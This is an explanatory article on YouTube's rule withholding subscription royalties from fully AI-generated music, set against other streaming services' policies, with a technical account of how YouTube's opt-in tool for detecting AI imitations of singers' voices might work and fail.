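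Spotify said the badge is "about the artist's public identity, not about how the music was made". A songwriter who sang every note but appeared as a realistic generated face could therefore lose recommendations, while someone who released Suno songs under their own name and photograph could avoid the badge. YouTube's payout rule would instead favour the songwriter.

Spotify still pays standard royalties on genuine plays of AI music, according to *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (Houghton, 2026). But it pays nothing for a track with fewer than 1,000 streams. Spotify introduced this threshold to discourage artificial plays, according to The Quietus' *Spotify Removes 75 Million 'Spam' Tracks Amid AI Crackdown*. Flynn reported that Spotify also sees it as a way to avoid paying for AI tracks.

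The threshold works best against large catalogues of obscure songs. Someone with 10,000 generated tracks at 900 plays each would have nine million plays and earn nothing. The rule doesn't use an AI detector, so it avoids detection errors. But a little-known human singer with 900 plays also earns nothing, and a fully AI-generated hit still earns its usual royalties.

### What YouTube means by "low-quality"

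YouTube bases subscription payouts on whether a track is "fully AI" and recommendations on whether it is "low-quality". The first label describes how someone made the track, and the second is a judgment about the result or the way someone uploads it. Someone who spends weeks on one fully AI-generated song may therefore lose the subscription money but keep the recommendations. Hundreds of hurried songs with the same human drum part may still earn the money but get fewer recommendations.

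The same distinction applies to YouTube Music's editorial playlists. Diab told Billboard, as Houghton reported, that these remain open to fully AI-generated songs in creative new formats. YouTube could therefore promote a song to subscribers and pay its owner nothing when they played it. A human artist who might otherwise have had that place on the playlist would lose plays, even though the AI song took no money from the pool.

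Neither Flynn nor Houghton reports a precise test for low quality. Diab's emphasis on spam suggests that YouTube looks for mass uploads and repetition, but it might also use skips and complaints, as Spotify does. A check for skips might affect someone who uploads a dull but original AI song, but a check for mass uploads would not.

YouTube says it wants to connect fans with "high-quality music made by humans", as Hutchinson reported, but there is also some tension between favouring quality and favouring human work. An excellent AI song will reach fewer people if YouTube gives all human-made music an advantage, but it should compete on equal terms if YouTube reduces only spam. A musician cannot tell from a fall in plays which is happening.

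### Should YouTube ban fully AI-generated music?

Diab told Flynn that YouTube's history as a site for user uploads makes it more reluctant to ban whole categories of content that could find audiences. Some AI music has found an audience, including songs by Breaking Rust and Xania Monet. If YouTube had banned fully AI-generated music, it might have lost both acts.

Australia's best-known example is an Australian producer's version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" with AI-generated vocals and drums. It reached number two on a national singles chart in May 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that it had spent 16 weeks in the top 20 by late August. The song shows that people will listen to new uses of AI, but it supports Diab's argument less than it first seems to, because it is apparently only partly AI-generated. A ban like Tidal's would therefore allow it, although one like Bandcamp's might not.

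A ban would also be harder to apply on YouTube than on Tidal, which can enforce much of its ban by refusing deliveries from distributors. YouTube would have to decide what to do about a wedding video with a generated love song, or a cooking channel with generated background music. Removing a whole video because of its soundtrack would be a severe penalty.

But YouTube could ban fully AI-generated tracks from the YouTube Music catalogue and still allow them in ordinary videos. New forms could still find an audience there, and subscribers would have a music service without fully AI-generated tracks. Diab's argument about an open upload site is a good reason to allow the videos, but a weaker reason to accept the same tracks from distributors.

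Critics suspect a financial motive. In an August article for Creative Bloq, *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop*, the journalist Tom May argued that an advertising business gains from more videos and more viewing time, whether or not people enjoy what they watch. He wrote that subscription services have to protect a shared royalty pool, while a mediocre AI video on YouTube merely "adds another shelf to the shop".

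May's argument leaves out YouTube's subscription pool, which gives YouTube the same problem as Spotify. More uploads don't necessarily bring in more advertising money either. If YouTube's AI tracks resemble Tidal's, almost all get no plays, so they show no advertisements and only add to storage costs. YouTube would gain mainly from the few that people play for a long time, such as sleep music, and some of those listeners would otherwise have played a human-made video on YouTube.

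How a service earns its money also doesn't explain the different policies. Spotify depends largely on subscriptions, yet it pays for AI music and has not banned it. It has also signed agreements with Universal and the music publisher Kobalt for a paid AI tool that lets fans make covers and remixes, with a share for the artists and songwriters who take part. Google has a similar interest in AI music because it owns Lyria, and a YouTube ban on fully AI-generated tracks would cover what Lyria produces on its own.

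YouTube also has a financial reason to restrict AI music. Hutchinson pointed out that it needs good relations with the music industry to remain a leading place to promote songs. Excluding AI tracks from subscription payouts helps those relations and costs YouTube little, since the money would otherwise have gone to the tracks' owners. Recommending AI music less could reduce YouTube's advertising income, so it is better evidence that the company will give up money to limit such music. But the reduced recommendations apply only to low-quality tracks, which may not have earned much anyway.

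The objection would be weaker if YouTube also barred AI acts from earning ad revenue. In July it listed "AI personas" among content that cannot earn money, according to Creative Bloq. If that covers invented singers, some fully AI-generated songs could lose their ad revenue as well as their subscription money. It would then matter whether YouTube stopped showing ads with those songs or kept the income for itself.

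## Whether withholding the money is fair

Diab defended the payout rule on the ground that subscription money "should benefit the people who make the music". Together with his point to Flynn about the shared pool, this gives an argument with three premises:

1. Subscribers pay for music made by people.
2. Those people share a pool, so streams of AI tracks take money from them.
3. Nobody has as strong a claim to payment for a fully AI-generated track as a musician has for a recording.

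The premise about the pool is the easiest to prove, but it cannot justify the rule without the one about who made the track.

### What subscribers pay for

In a statement published by Stereogum, Michael Nash, Universal's chief digital officer, said that people buy and keep music subscriptions because of artists and songwriters. The Deezer study in which 97% of people could not recognize AI music gives this some support. In that study, 80% wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated songs and 52% wanted to keep them out of the charts where human-made songs compete, according to One More Shot's *YouTube's AI Music Button Changes Everything*. But 52% is a narrow majority, and neither figure shows how people want a service to divide their fees.

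The obvious objection to withholding the money is that listeners chose the song. In November 2026, an AI-generated song reached number one on South Korea's Melon Top 100 for the first time (Ang, 2026, *The music industry is slowly making peace with AI*). But a subscription buys access to a whole catalogue, and some people buy YouTube Premium mainly to avoid advertisements on videos.

YouTube could reply that services have never paid for every play. Spotify, for example, pays nothing for a human singer's track with 900 streams, however much its listeners like it. A weaker reply is that many listeners don't know that a song is AI-generated. This will become less convincing as more songs are labeled, because someone who sees the label and plays the song again has made an informed choice.

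### Whose money an AI stream takes

Suppose YouTube had only two subscribers, Ana and Ben, who each contributed $10 to the pool. Ana plays 300 songs by human artists, and Ben knowingly plays 700 fully AI-generated songs.

| How the service divides the $20 | Human artists | Owners of AI tracks |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to all streams | $6 | $14 |
| Each subscriber's fee among the tracks that person played | $10 | $10 |
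| YouTube's rule, if it shares out the withheld money | $20 | $0 |

When the service counts all streams together, $4 of Ana's money goes to AI tracks she never played, so YouTube's complaint about the shared pool is correct. But dividing each subscriber's fee among only the tracks that subscriber played would solve that problem and still let Ben pay for the music he likes. It would also make streaming fraud much less profitable, because a fake account could never earn more than its owner paid in.

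YouTube's rule goes further and gives all of Ben's $10 to artists he did not play. Dilution alone cannot justify this, because human music causes dilution too. If Ben had played 700 piano pieces by a human composer, Ana's favourite singers would have lost the same $4.

Artists' advocates usually object both to the number of streams and to musicians having to compete with products built from their own work. The Trichordist's *Say No to Suno* criticizes the mass distribution of AI works "sourced from our music", which then "dilute our royalties".

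Some critics think the pool was unfair to begin with. The A.V. Club blamed streaming services for a business model that has artists working relentlessly for very little money and suits people who can produce songs automatically. The exclusion leaves that model in place, and the extra money for each artist is probably small. The A.V. Club still considered the exclusion "a pretty good starter move", since most people who upload dozens of similar Suno tracks are presumably doing it for the money.

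### Whether anyone made the track

When Tidal stopped paying for AI music, it stated the principle more fully than YouTube did. It wanted royalties to go to works "directly produced, written, and performed by people", according to 404 Media's *Tidal says it won't pay royalties for AI generated music*. A fully AI-generated track has no human performer, and US copyright law does not treat someone who only writes prompts as the track's author.

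The generator also learned from other people's recordings, often without their "consent, credit, or compensation", as *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025) argues. Ang reported that Manon Dave, a music producer who works in research and development at the BBC, told a conference that "everyone's stuff got stolen at the same time".

People who use generators reply that they do creative work. In Hypebot's *Shame on Them* (2026), the songwriter Wesley Tibbets wrote that a "content factory" and a songwriter who spends weeks on lyrics, melody and the sound of a record may both use AI but "are not doing the same thing."

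In support of this view, Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, has said that more than 80% of songs on Suno come from its Custom Mode, in which users shape the lyrics, style and structure (Boles, 2026, *Suno Backs YouTube AI Payout Cut, Plans Human Badge*). This shows that most songs involve more than a single prompt box, but it doesn't measure how much work people put in. Songs with lyrics pasted in from a chatbot would presumably count towards the 80% too.

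Telisha Jones, who writes Xania Monet's lyrics, has a much better claim to the money. If she hired a singer and a band to record her words, the track would contain no generative AI and earn subscription money. Because she uses Suno instead, her track probably earns none, although she has done the same writing.

YouTube could defend the difference by pointing out that the singer and band would also have done some of the work, and that Suno's version has no performers to pay. This is a good reason to withhold the recording's share, but not the songwriter's. Since music publishers already receive separate subscription statements, YouTube could pay nothing for the recording and still pay for human-written lyrics.

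Tibbets also accused the industry of a double standard. In 2024 Warner Music Nashville released a single by Randy Travis, whose voice had been damaged by a stroke. The single used AI to recreate his voice from a performance by another singer, James Dupré. A national radio company later acknowledged that it had exempted the song from its ban on AI music. Tibbets doubted that an unknown songwriter would get the same chance to explain.

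YouTube's rule should avoid that problem. People sang and played on the Travis single, so it should count as partly AI-generated, and so should an unknown artist's recording made the same way. But the rule still favours songwriters with money. A songwriter who can't sing can stay in the pool by hiring a session singer, but may lose the subscription income if they can't afford one.

### Why the line is at "fully"

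The best available evidence against stricter rules is the Ditto Music survey, in which 47% of independent artists said they used AI somewhere in their process. Boles thought the survey helped explain YouTube's choice, though nothing shows that YouTube relied on it. Dave said that more and more musicians see AI as "a tool in the toolbox".

The survey may not represent all musicians, because a distributor can most easily reach those who already release music online, and they may be more likely than others to use AI. Ditto also has a commercial interest in rules that let its customers keep earning. The 47% is a share of artists, not of tracks or streams.

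A common practice isn't necessarily fair. The other 53% of the artists could object that a singer with generated drums earns as much per stream as a band that pays a drummer. If subscription money should go to the people who make the music, part of the singer's payment is hard to justify.

YouTube could reduce payments according to the share of AI in each track, but researchers can so far only roughly estimate that share. Withholding money only from fully AI-generated tracks is a less precise way to decide who deserves what, but it avoids disputes over whether a song is 40% or 50% human.

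### Why advertising is different

In *The right side of history*, YouTube called advertising and subscriptions its "twin engine" of revenue, but the payout rule covers only subscriptions. If the money should benefit the people who make the music, it is unclear why advertising revenue should be treated differently.

Diab answers that AI tracks can earn ad revenue but cannot draw on the shared pool. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on dilution and leaves the question of authorship unsettled. If Jones has no claim to payment for a Monet recording, she should not get the ad revenue. If she does have a claim, YouTube needs to explain why protecting other artists from dilution justifies paying her no subscription income.

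The same reasoning should apply to the advertising money YouTube pools, such as the money from Shorts. Until YouTube excludes AI tracks from that money too, its position is incomplete by its own standard.

Allowing ads also benefits YouTube, which keeps part of the revenue. But the subscription rule may matter more over time. Alphabet's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, said in April that YouTube's subscription revenue was growing faster than its advertising revenue, particularly from Music and Premium, according to a headline roundup by Jaybird (2026).

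### Who asked for the rule

All three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, lobbied for the rule, according to Houghton. They stand to gain the most in dollars because they have the most streams.

That does not make the rule unfair, since an independent artist's income would rise by the same percentage. But wrongly excluded tracks are a greater risk for independent musicians. A major label can call its contacts at YouTube, while an independent musician needs an appeal process, and YouTube has not published one.

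Universal gave the payout rule its clearest endorsement. Nash called it "a very meaningful step" and the kind of leadership artists should expect "from every platform". The other two endorsements in Diab's post did not mention payouts. The singer Daddy Yankee praised the voice tool, and Jonathan Strauss, chief executive of Create Music Group, praised YouTube for "carefully navigating this new frontier with its partners".

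Sony and Warner also back the voice tool, according to Boles. Two days before the announcement, Warner's Asia-Pacific president, Lofai Lo, said that everybody working with AI should respect "the value of music", and that "the economics" and "the deal-making" should reflect this. Lo was talking about AI in general, so the remark is not an endorsement of YouTube's rule.

More surprisingly, Suno agrees with YouTube. Shulman wrote on December 7 that payment should centre on "rewarding human artistry and creativity", and Boles noted that Suno was the first music generator company to support the rule publicly. Suno will soon offer two tools:

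- Liner Notes, private links that show how much human effort went into a song, which users can share with distributors or streaming services;
- an optional "human-authored" badge for songs with a minimum amount of human creativity.

Suno has not published the threshold for its "human-authored" badge, according to Boles. Faisal (2026), in *Suno Backs YouTube's AI-Music Crackdown With 'Human-Authored' Badges and Liner Notes*, reported that in practice a song would need more than one prompt. If so, Suno could give the badge to a song that YouTube considers fully AI-generated, because YouTube does not count repeated prompting as a human-made part.

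Suno therefore supports the principle but seems to want a more generous definition. It also has a conflict of interest, because its customers want to get paid. Boles expects YouTube and Tidal to ask for independent checks, such as running audio detection or examining the separate parts of a recording, before a badge affects any payment. Suno's records could still be useful evidence, particularly if they showed that a user had uploaded a real vocal.

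### Labels that license generators

The record companies do not oppose AI music in principle. Warner settled its copyright case against Suno in November 2025 and agreed to license music to it. Ang reported that artists can choose whether to let Suno use their names, voices and likenesses in exchange for payment. The music company BMG and TuneCore's parent, Believe, have since signed deals too, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch* (2026).

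Universal and Sony are still suing Suno over the training of its earlier models. Suno has admitted that it obtained audio from YouTube for training, but it accuses the two companies of anticompetitive conduct that extends "an unlawful monopoly" over music. Suno says its newest models, released in September, use no data from either company.

Universal has its own plans to earn money from AI. It is working with Spotify on a covers and remixes tool that could launch in early 2027 for $4 to $5 a month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026). The labels can support both this tool and YouTube's exclusion without contradiction if their main demand is payment for the use of their music.

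YouTube's rule does not depend on whether a generator company has paid for its training data. A song made entirely with Suno's licensed model loses its subscription money, while a song with a human singer and a backing track from an unlicensed generator still earns it. The rule therefore does little for musicians who mainly object to their recordings being used without permission.

### Google's two roles

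Google decides which tracks YouTube pays for and also supplies Lyria, one of the AI generators people use to make music. Because the rules withhold money only from "fully" AI-generated tracks, working musicians can use Lyria and still get paid, which protects its value as a tool for them.

There is no evidence that YouTube favours Lyria over its rivals. The exclusion also applies to songs made with Lyria, and YouTube may find them more easily than other AI tracks because Google can read Lyria's watermark. If YouTube published how many tracks from each generator it excludes, outsiders could check for favouritism.

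Elsewhere on YouTube, Google's interests conflict more clearly with those of musicians. Jaybird's roundup also describes a tool that lets video creators replace copyrighted songs with royalty-free AI instrumentals. A creator might use it to avoid a Content ID claim. The song's owner would then lose any advertising income from that video, and the payout rule would not help because it covers only subscriptions.

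Independent artists have also sued Google, claiming that it used music from YouTube to train Lyria 3, as Boles noted on December 5, citing Music Business Worldwide. Boles did not mention a ruling, and the claim is still an allegation. If it is true, the payout rule does not compensate these artists for the training, because they would get the same small percentage increase as musicians whose recordings Google never used.

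## Finding AI imitations of a singer's voice

YouTube is introducing vocal likeness detection, an opt-in tool for finding AI imitations of singers' voices. Diab announced it with the payout rule, which does not stop people from copying a voice. When the tool finds a match, it alerts enrolled artists, or their labels and administrators, Houghton reported. YouTube has not published the tool's method, its error rates or the number of artists who have joined.

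### From Content ID to likeness detection

YouTube first planned the tool as part of Content ID. In its September 2024 announcement, *New tools to protect creators and artists*, it promised a pilot for early 2025. On a later page about its approach to AI, YouTube said it was piloting the technology with partners, still within Content ID. Neither that page nor the December announcement includes results from the pilot.

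By December 2026, YouTube was presenting the tool as a form of likeness detection, alongside its tool for faces. This could help singers who don't own their recordings. If a former label owns everything a singer has released, the label controls those recordings in Content ID, but the singer still has a voice to protect. YouTube has not said who counts as a singer's representative if a label and a manager both want the role.

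YouTube has published enrolment rules only for the face tool. To enrol, an adult who owns or manages a channel agrees to biometric scanning and submits an ID and a selfie video, which YouTube can take up to five days to verify. *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) explains that YouTube turns the selfie video into a template, a mathematical representation of the face, and checks each new upload once against the templates of everyone enrolled.

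| | Face tool | Singing-voice tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who can enrol | Adults, in countries where the tool is available | Artists who opt in; detailed rules not published |
| Proof of identity | Government ID and selfie video | Not published |
| Reference material | Selfie video and images from the person's own YouTube videos | Not published |
| What YouTube scans | New uploads, once each | "YouTube"; not clear whether this includes older uploads |
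| Who sees the matches | The person and others with access to the channel's matches | The artist or a representative |

The face tool checks only new videos. If the voice tool does the same, an artist who joins today will get no alerts about voice clones already online.

Some of the face tool's rules would also work badly for singers. A 17-year-old singer could not enrol, and a dead singer's estate could not provide the required selfie video. YouTube has not said whether an estate can use the voice tool.

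The face tool is getting its own voice feature, which is easy to confuse with the new tool for singing voices. In *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, Macdonald (2026) described the feature as an extra layer to make matches more accurate. According to Stout's *Made on YouTube 2026*, it covers speaking voices and was due later in 2026. On its help page, YouTube tells people who enrol their faces that it will process the audio in their videos and may later ask for a voice sample.

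To find one enrolled face, YouTube has to scan the faces of people who never signed up. It says it immediately discards their data. A voice tool would have to analyze other singers in the same way, but YouTube has not published what it does with those singers' data.

### A new song has no recording to match

In early September 2026, someone uploaded "I'm Back", an almost 12-minute track with an AI imitation of the rapper Eminem. Within about a week it had more than 100,000 views. *Someone AI-Generated a Completely Fake Eminem Song and It's Going Viral* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the track also appeared above some of Eminem's real hits in a YouTube search for his name.

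Twenty-six years ago, Eminem released a different song with the same title as the fake, but Content ID compares sounds, not titles. If the fake's vocals and backing are both new, Content ID has no existing recording to match them to.

Content ID can still catch some voice clones indirectly. *From Real to Cloned Singer Identification* (Desblancs, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues, 2024) points out that people often put a cloned voice over a famous instrumental. If the upload reuses the original backing track, Content ID may recognize it. The owner of that recording can then make a claim, but may have no connection with the singer whose voice was copied.

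The new tool may not cover the Eminem track either. YouTube's 2023 promise on removals mentioned both singing and rapping voices, while Diab's post mentions only singing.

### Checking for synthesis and comparing voices

A tool like the one Diab describes has to check both whether a voice is synthetic and whether it resembles an enrolled artist's. Checking only for synthetic voices would flag every AI song with vocals, including songs by invented singers, while checking only for resemblance would flag the artist's own albums and fans' concert videos. The face tool already has a similar problem, because it sometimes shows people real footage of themselves.

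Researchers usually compare voices by training a model to turn a few seconds of singing into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the voice. Desblancs and colleagues at Deezer gave their model pairs of six-second segments from different songs by the same singer. Training pushed the embeddings of each pair closer together and those of different singers further apart.

A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

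*similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)*

Here *a* and *b* are two embeddings, *a · b* is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |*a*| and |*b*| are their lengths. A real embedding may have 2,048 numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose an artist's reference is (3, 4) and an upload's embedding is (4, 3). The products add up to 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. A second upload, with the embedding (5, 0), has a similarity of 15 ÷ 25, or 0.6. If the threshold for a match is 0.8, the artist gets an alert about the first upload but not the second.

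A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but more missed clones. Researchers often summarize this trade-off with the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of mistake are equally common. At that threshold, a voice comparison with an equal error rate of 10% wrongly matches 10% of pairs from different singers and misses 10% of pairs from the same singer. The same measure works for synthesis checks, where the two mistakes are flagging human singing and missing synthetic singing.

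### Recognizing synthetic singing

A detector for fully AI-generated tracks is not enough to find imitated voices, because someone can put a cloned voice over human instruments. In tests by Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues, artificial vocals were among the hardest parts to detect.

*SingFake* (2023) introduced a dataset of about 29 hours of real singing and 29 hours of fakes, covering 40 singers and five languages. Detectors built for speech improved substantially after training on these songs, but still had trouble with unfamiliar singers, languages, musical styles and audio compression. Loud backing music can also hide the traces that synthesis leaves in a voice.

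A research competition followed in 2024. Its main test used the *CtrSVDD* dataset (Zang, Shi and colleagues, 2024), which has 48 hours of real vocals and 260 hours of fakes made by 14 methods. The best of the 47 teams that entered had an equal error rate of 1.65% (Zhang, Zang and colleagues, *SVDD 2024*, 2024). At that rate, a detector would wrongly flag 16,500 of every million human vocals.

The vocals in this test had no accompaniment, so the winning score is weak evidence of how well detection works on finished songs. The organizers also prepared a more realistic collection, WildSVDD, from songs on social media. The competition's evaluation plan, *SVDD Challenge 2024* (2024), lists 3,223 songs by 97 singers, with labels checked by people who knew the singers' work. But the organizers reported only their own baseline detectors' results for these songs.

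*Joint Fullband-Subband Modeling for High-Resolution SingFake Detection* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the detection of AI-generated singing in audio at 16,000 samples per second, the usual rate for such detectors, and at 44,100. The lower rate cannot represent frequencies above 8,000 hertz, while the higher one reaches 22,050. The detector using the higher rate performed significantly better, so YouTube should get better results from an original upload than from a copy reduced to the lower rate.

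*Which Layer to Trust?* (Hurt and Yang, 2026) studies detectors built on large speech models, which process sound in a series of layers. Researchers commonly choose one layer and feed its output to a detector. Hurt and Yang trained a separate detector on every layer of two such models.

In the final test, the layers that had looked best during development had equal error rates 2.3 and 4.1 percentage points higher than those of the best layers. In one model, the middle layers worked best on clean audio, but the upper layers performed about as well when the researchers added reverberation, the lingering echo of a large room. Producers routinely add reverberation to vocals, so a company that tunes its detector only on clean singing could choose the wrong settings for ordinary songs.

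### Identifying the singer

Accompaniment also makes it harder to tell whose voice a recording contains. Desblancs and colleagues trained one model on complete songs, one on vocals that software had separated from the music, and one on both. In a test on real recordings with 700 possible singers, the model trained on complete songs was right 69.8% of the time, the one trained on both 74.5%, and the vocals-only model 80.9%.

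The researchers also collected 377 songs from YouTube with cloned voices of 67 singers. All three models did considerably worse on these, especially the two trained on complete songs. Those two had probably learned, in part, to recognize each singer's usual accompaniment, so a country singer's clone over an electronic track would seem less similar to the original singer. Separating the vocals first reduces this problem, but it requires a lot of extra processing for a catalogue of millions of tracks.

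When the vocals-only model had to choose among 1,500 singers, its top five guesses included the right one for about 86% of country and folk songs, 73% of pop and hip-hop songs, and only 42% of electronic songs. Desblancs and colleagues think vocal effects such as reverb and vocoder, which makes a voice sound robotic, explain these differences. The model showed no bias toward any of the ten most common languages.

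In *Not All Deepfakes Are Created Equal*, Salvi, Koops and Quinton (2025) of Universal Music Group instead trained a singer-identification model only on real recordings, from a private collection of 134,826 tracks by 2,000 singers. Such a system can learn a voice from an artist's existing albums, without examples of clones. The table gives the model's equal error rates.

| Test recordings | Equal error rate |
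|---|---|
| Real songs from the private collection | 4.3% |
| Real songs from another collection, Artist20 | 15.6% |
| Real and cloned songs from social media (WildSVDD) | 19.2% |
| Real and cloned vocals without accompaniment (CtrSVDD) | 30.3% |

A model trained on speech did worse on all four, averaging 21.2% compared with 17.4%. A spoken sample from an artist may therefore be a poor substitute for recordings of the artist singing.

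The high error rate on unaccompanied vocals came mainly from some of the cloning methods. The model's equal error rate was 8.8% for the easiest method and 36.1% for the hardest. The researchers listened to the clones from the worst group and found that many did not sound much like the original singer, so a tool that fails to match those clones is arguably right.

They therefore added a filter that removes obvious fakes before the model compares voices. Among the remaining tracks, the equal error rate fell from 30.3% to 16.8% on the unaccompanied vocals and from 19.2% to 15.6% on the songs from social media. Part of the improvement comes from leaving out the hardest clones. The social media test was also small, with 247 tracks by six artists.

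The filter depends on the assumption that an obvious fake does little harm, which the Eminem track calls into question. Tangermann thought its "plasticky" vocals gave it away, yet several commenters congratulated Eminem on the song. If a filter had removed it as a poor fake, the system would have avoided a difficult comparison, but Eminem would not have received an alert.

The Universal system also accepts both convincing fakes and real recordings, so a match identifies the voice but doesn't show that AI produced it. YouTube's own tool would need a check for synthetic voices that works on the best clones, which are the hardest to detect.

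### Ten billion comparisons

Even a very accurate voice comparison can produce many wrong alerts, because YouTube has to compare so many uploads with so many artists. Suppose 10,000 artists enrol and YouTube receives a million uploads with singing. Comparing every upload with every artist takes 10 billion comparisons. If only one comparison in 10 million gives a false match, there will still be 1,000 wrong alerts.

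That is one alert for every ten artists. If a million such uploads arrived every day, there would be 365,000 alerts a year, or an average of about 36 per artist. A singer with a common type of voice would get more than one with a very unusual voice.

The published systems are far less accurate than this at their equal error rates. The best equal error rate in the Universal study was 4.3%, which would produce about 430 million false matches in 10 billion comparisons. YouTube would have to set a much stricter threshold, and an equal error rate does not show how many clones a system would still find at that threshold.

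YouTube would make fewer comparisons if it compared voices only in uploads that a synthesis check had flagged as synthetic. The table shows how much this would help.

| Uploads compared | Comparisons | Wrong alerts at 1 false match in 10 million | Wrong alerts at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 million | 10 billion | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 40% flagged as synthetic | 4 billion | 400 | 4,000 |
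| 1% flagged as synthetic | 100 million | 10 | 100 |

The 1% row might suit home videos and concert clips, most of which contain human singing. The 40% row is closer to what distributors deliver, judging by Deezer's figures. As more people use music generators, the synthesis check will rule out fewer uploads, and the result will depend more on how well the tool compares voices.

As with flags on AI tracks, the share of alerts that are wrong depends on how many clones there are. If the million uploads included 500 clones of enrolled artists and YouTube found 400 of them, 1,000 wrong alerts would outnumber the correct ones by more than two to one. With ten wrong alerts, almost every alert would be correct. But any clone that the synthesis check misclassified as human would never reach the voice comparison.

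### Soundalikes, authorized clones, ageing voices and duets

A tribute singer may sound almost exactly like the original artist. The voice comparison should find a match, so only the synthesis check can prevent a wrong alert. Even at the 1.65% error rate of the competition's best team, the check would wrongly flag about 17 of every 1,000 such recordings. The rate could well be higher for songs with accompaniment and heavy effects.

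In August 2026, YouTube announced four grounds for disputing a likeness claim, which can concern a face or a voice (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*). One covers content that is "not altered or made with AI", which a tribute singer could use. Another covers videos in which the named person does not appear.

The case is harder if the tribute singer lets someone clone their voice. The resulting song is synthetic and sounds like the famous artist, so it would be reasonable for the tool to flag it, even though nobody used the famous artist's recordings. A detector can measure how similar two voices are, but it can't determine whose recordings were used to make the clone.

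An artist's authorized voice clone causes a different kind of unwanted alert. Randy Travis approved the AI recreation of his voice on his 2024 single. If he enrolled, the tool could correctly identify the voice as a synthetic version of his and alert him to his own record. Fans' uploads of the single could trigger more alerts.

Alerts about authorized songs could become a common nuisance as artists license their voices to companies such as Suno, whose users might make thousands of these songs. Consent is one of the grounds for disputing a likeness claim, but it would be simpler if YouTube let artists exempt certain tracks or channels in advance, so that they never received the alerts. YouTube has not described such an option.

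A singer's voice may also change so much between the ages of 20 and 70 that one reference cannot represent both. Someone could clone the young voice from early albums while YouTube compared uploads with recent recordings. Desblancs and colleagues found that singers with long discographies were harder to identify when the model had to choose among many singers. Ageing could be one reason, but so could changes in recording technology and musical style.

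YouTube could keep several references for each artist, from different periods. But with five references for each of the 10,000 artists, checking the million uploads would require 50 billion comparisons, and one false match per 10 million comparisons would produce 5,000 false alerts. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alerts but would miss more clones.

Duets are difficult because many systems produce one result for a whole song. "Heart on My Sleeve", the 2023 song that first drew wide attention to voice cloning, imitated both Drake and The Weeknd. The Universal system takes five ten-second excerpts from a song and averages their embeddings. If three excerpts contained only a perfect imitation of Drake and two only a perfect imitation of The Weeknd, and the two singers' embeddings had a similarity of 0, the average would have a similarity of 0.83 to Drake's embedding and 0.55 to The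 Weeknd's. With a threshold of 0.8, only Drake would get an alert.

The Deezer system would have the same problem for a different reason. It identifies the singer in each segment and takes a majority vote, so it would name the main singer and miss a cloned guest verse. Comparing each segment separately would find both voices, but it would again require many more comparisons. It would also help little when the two voices overlap, because software that separates vocals from instruments may leave both in the same vocal track.

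## Deciding whether to remove a voice imitation

When YouTube finds an AI imitation of a participating singer, the artist or a representative can ask for its removal or leave it online. A request does not guarantee removal. YouTube has not published criteria for requests made through the new tool, but under its older rules on imitated voices, it makes the final decision.

### Removing an imitation or leaving it up

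The strongest reason to ask for removal is that listeners may mistake the imitation for the singer's own work. Singers who license their voices also have a commercial reason, because fewer people will pay for permission if unlicensed clones are easy to find.

A fan's cover may be good publicity, and a removal request can annoy fans and draw attention to the song. Some musicians welcome imitations. In 2023 the Canadian singer Grimes invited people to use an AI version of her voice and offered to split the royalties from successful songs equally with them.

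The choice may not be final. In the face tool, people can archive a match, which leaves the video up, and request removal later. They can also withdraw a request, according to YouTube's help page. If the voice tool works the same way, a singer could leave a joking imitation online and request its removal later if people started to believe it was real.

### Why the artist cannot take the revenue

The voice tool does not yet have Content ID's option to collect an upload's ad revenue. Diab wanted to give artists control first and did not tell Flynn when YouTube might add the option or how it might share the money.

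Sharing advertising revenue with the imitated singer would be complicated. Content ID pays the owners of registered works, and a voice is not one. Suppose a fan's cover, sung in a cloned voice, earns $1,000 from advertisements. The song's publisher can already claim money through Content ID. If the imitated singer could too, YouTube would have to decide how to divide the $1,000 between them and whether the fan should keep any of it. The singer's label might also want a share.

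Wrong matches would also do more harm if each match moved money automatically. At present, an artist who gets a mistaken alert can ignore it. With automatic payments, a human singer who sounds like a star could lose income to that star, who has no right to it.

A singer who would accept a share of the revenue from a song that imitates their voice must now either let the uploader keep it all or try to have the song removed. This probably leads to more removals, since rights holders choose to monetize more than 90% of Content ID claims, according to YouTube's copyright transparency reports.

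### How YouTube judges a request

YouTube set out two procedures in 2023, in *Our approach to responsible AI innovation*. The first lets anyone complain about an AI imitation of their face or voice as a privacy violation. The second covers AI music that mimics an artist's singing or rapping. It was initially open only to labels and distributors that represented artists in YouTube's early AI music experiments.

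For privacy complaints, YouTube's current guidelines list these factors:

- whether the content is synthetic or altered, and whether viewers are told so;
- whether the person is uniquely identifiable;
- whether the imitation is realistic;
- whether it contains parody, satire or something else of public interest;
- whether it shows a well-known person in a sensitive situation, such as committing a crime or endorsing a product or political candidate.

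For the music procedure, YouTube named different factors: whether the content is the subject of news reporting, or of analysis or critique of the synthetic vocals. A critic who plays part of a cloned song to explain what is wrong with it should therefore be safe from removal. YouTube did not mention parody there, but it could still consider it, because the factors were only examples.

Diab did not say which factors apply to the new tool. The privacy factors seem most likely, because he presented it as an extension of the face tool, whose removal requests go through the privacy procedure. eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* reports that a match in the face tool does not lead to automatic removal, and that parody and satire remain protected. But labels can use the voice tool too, so YouTube may apply the music factors or a mixture of the two sets.

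Universal's Michael Nash endorsed the tool as a way to flag "deceptive imitations". This suggests a narrower test than Diab's wording, which covers any AI-generated content that simulates a participating artist's voice. If YouTube removed only deceptive songs, an uploader could keep a clone online by labelling it clearly.

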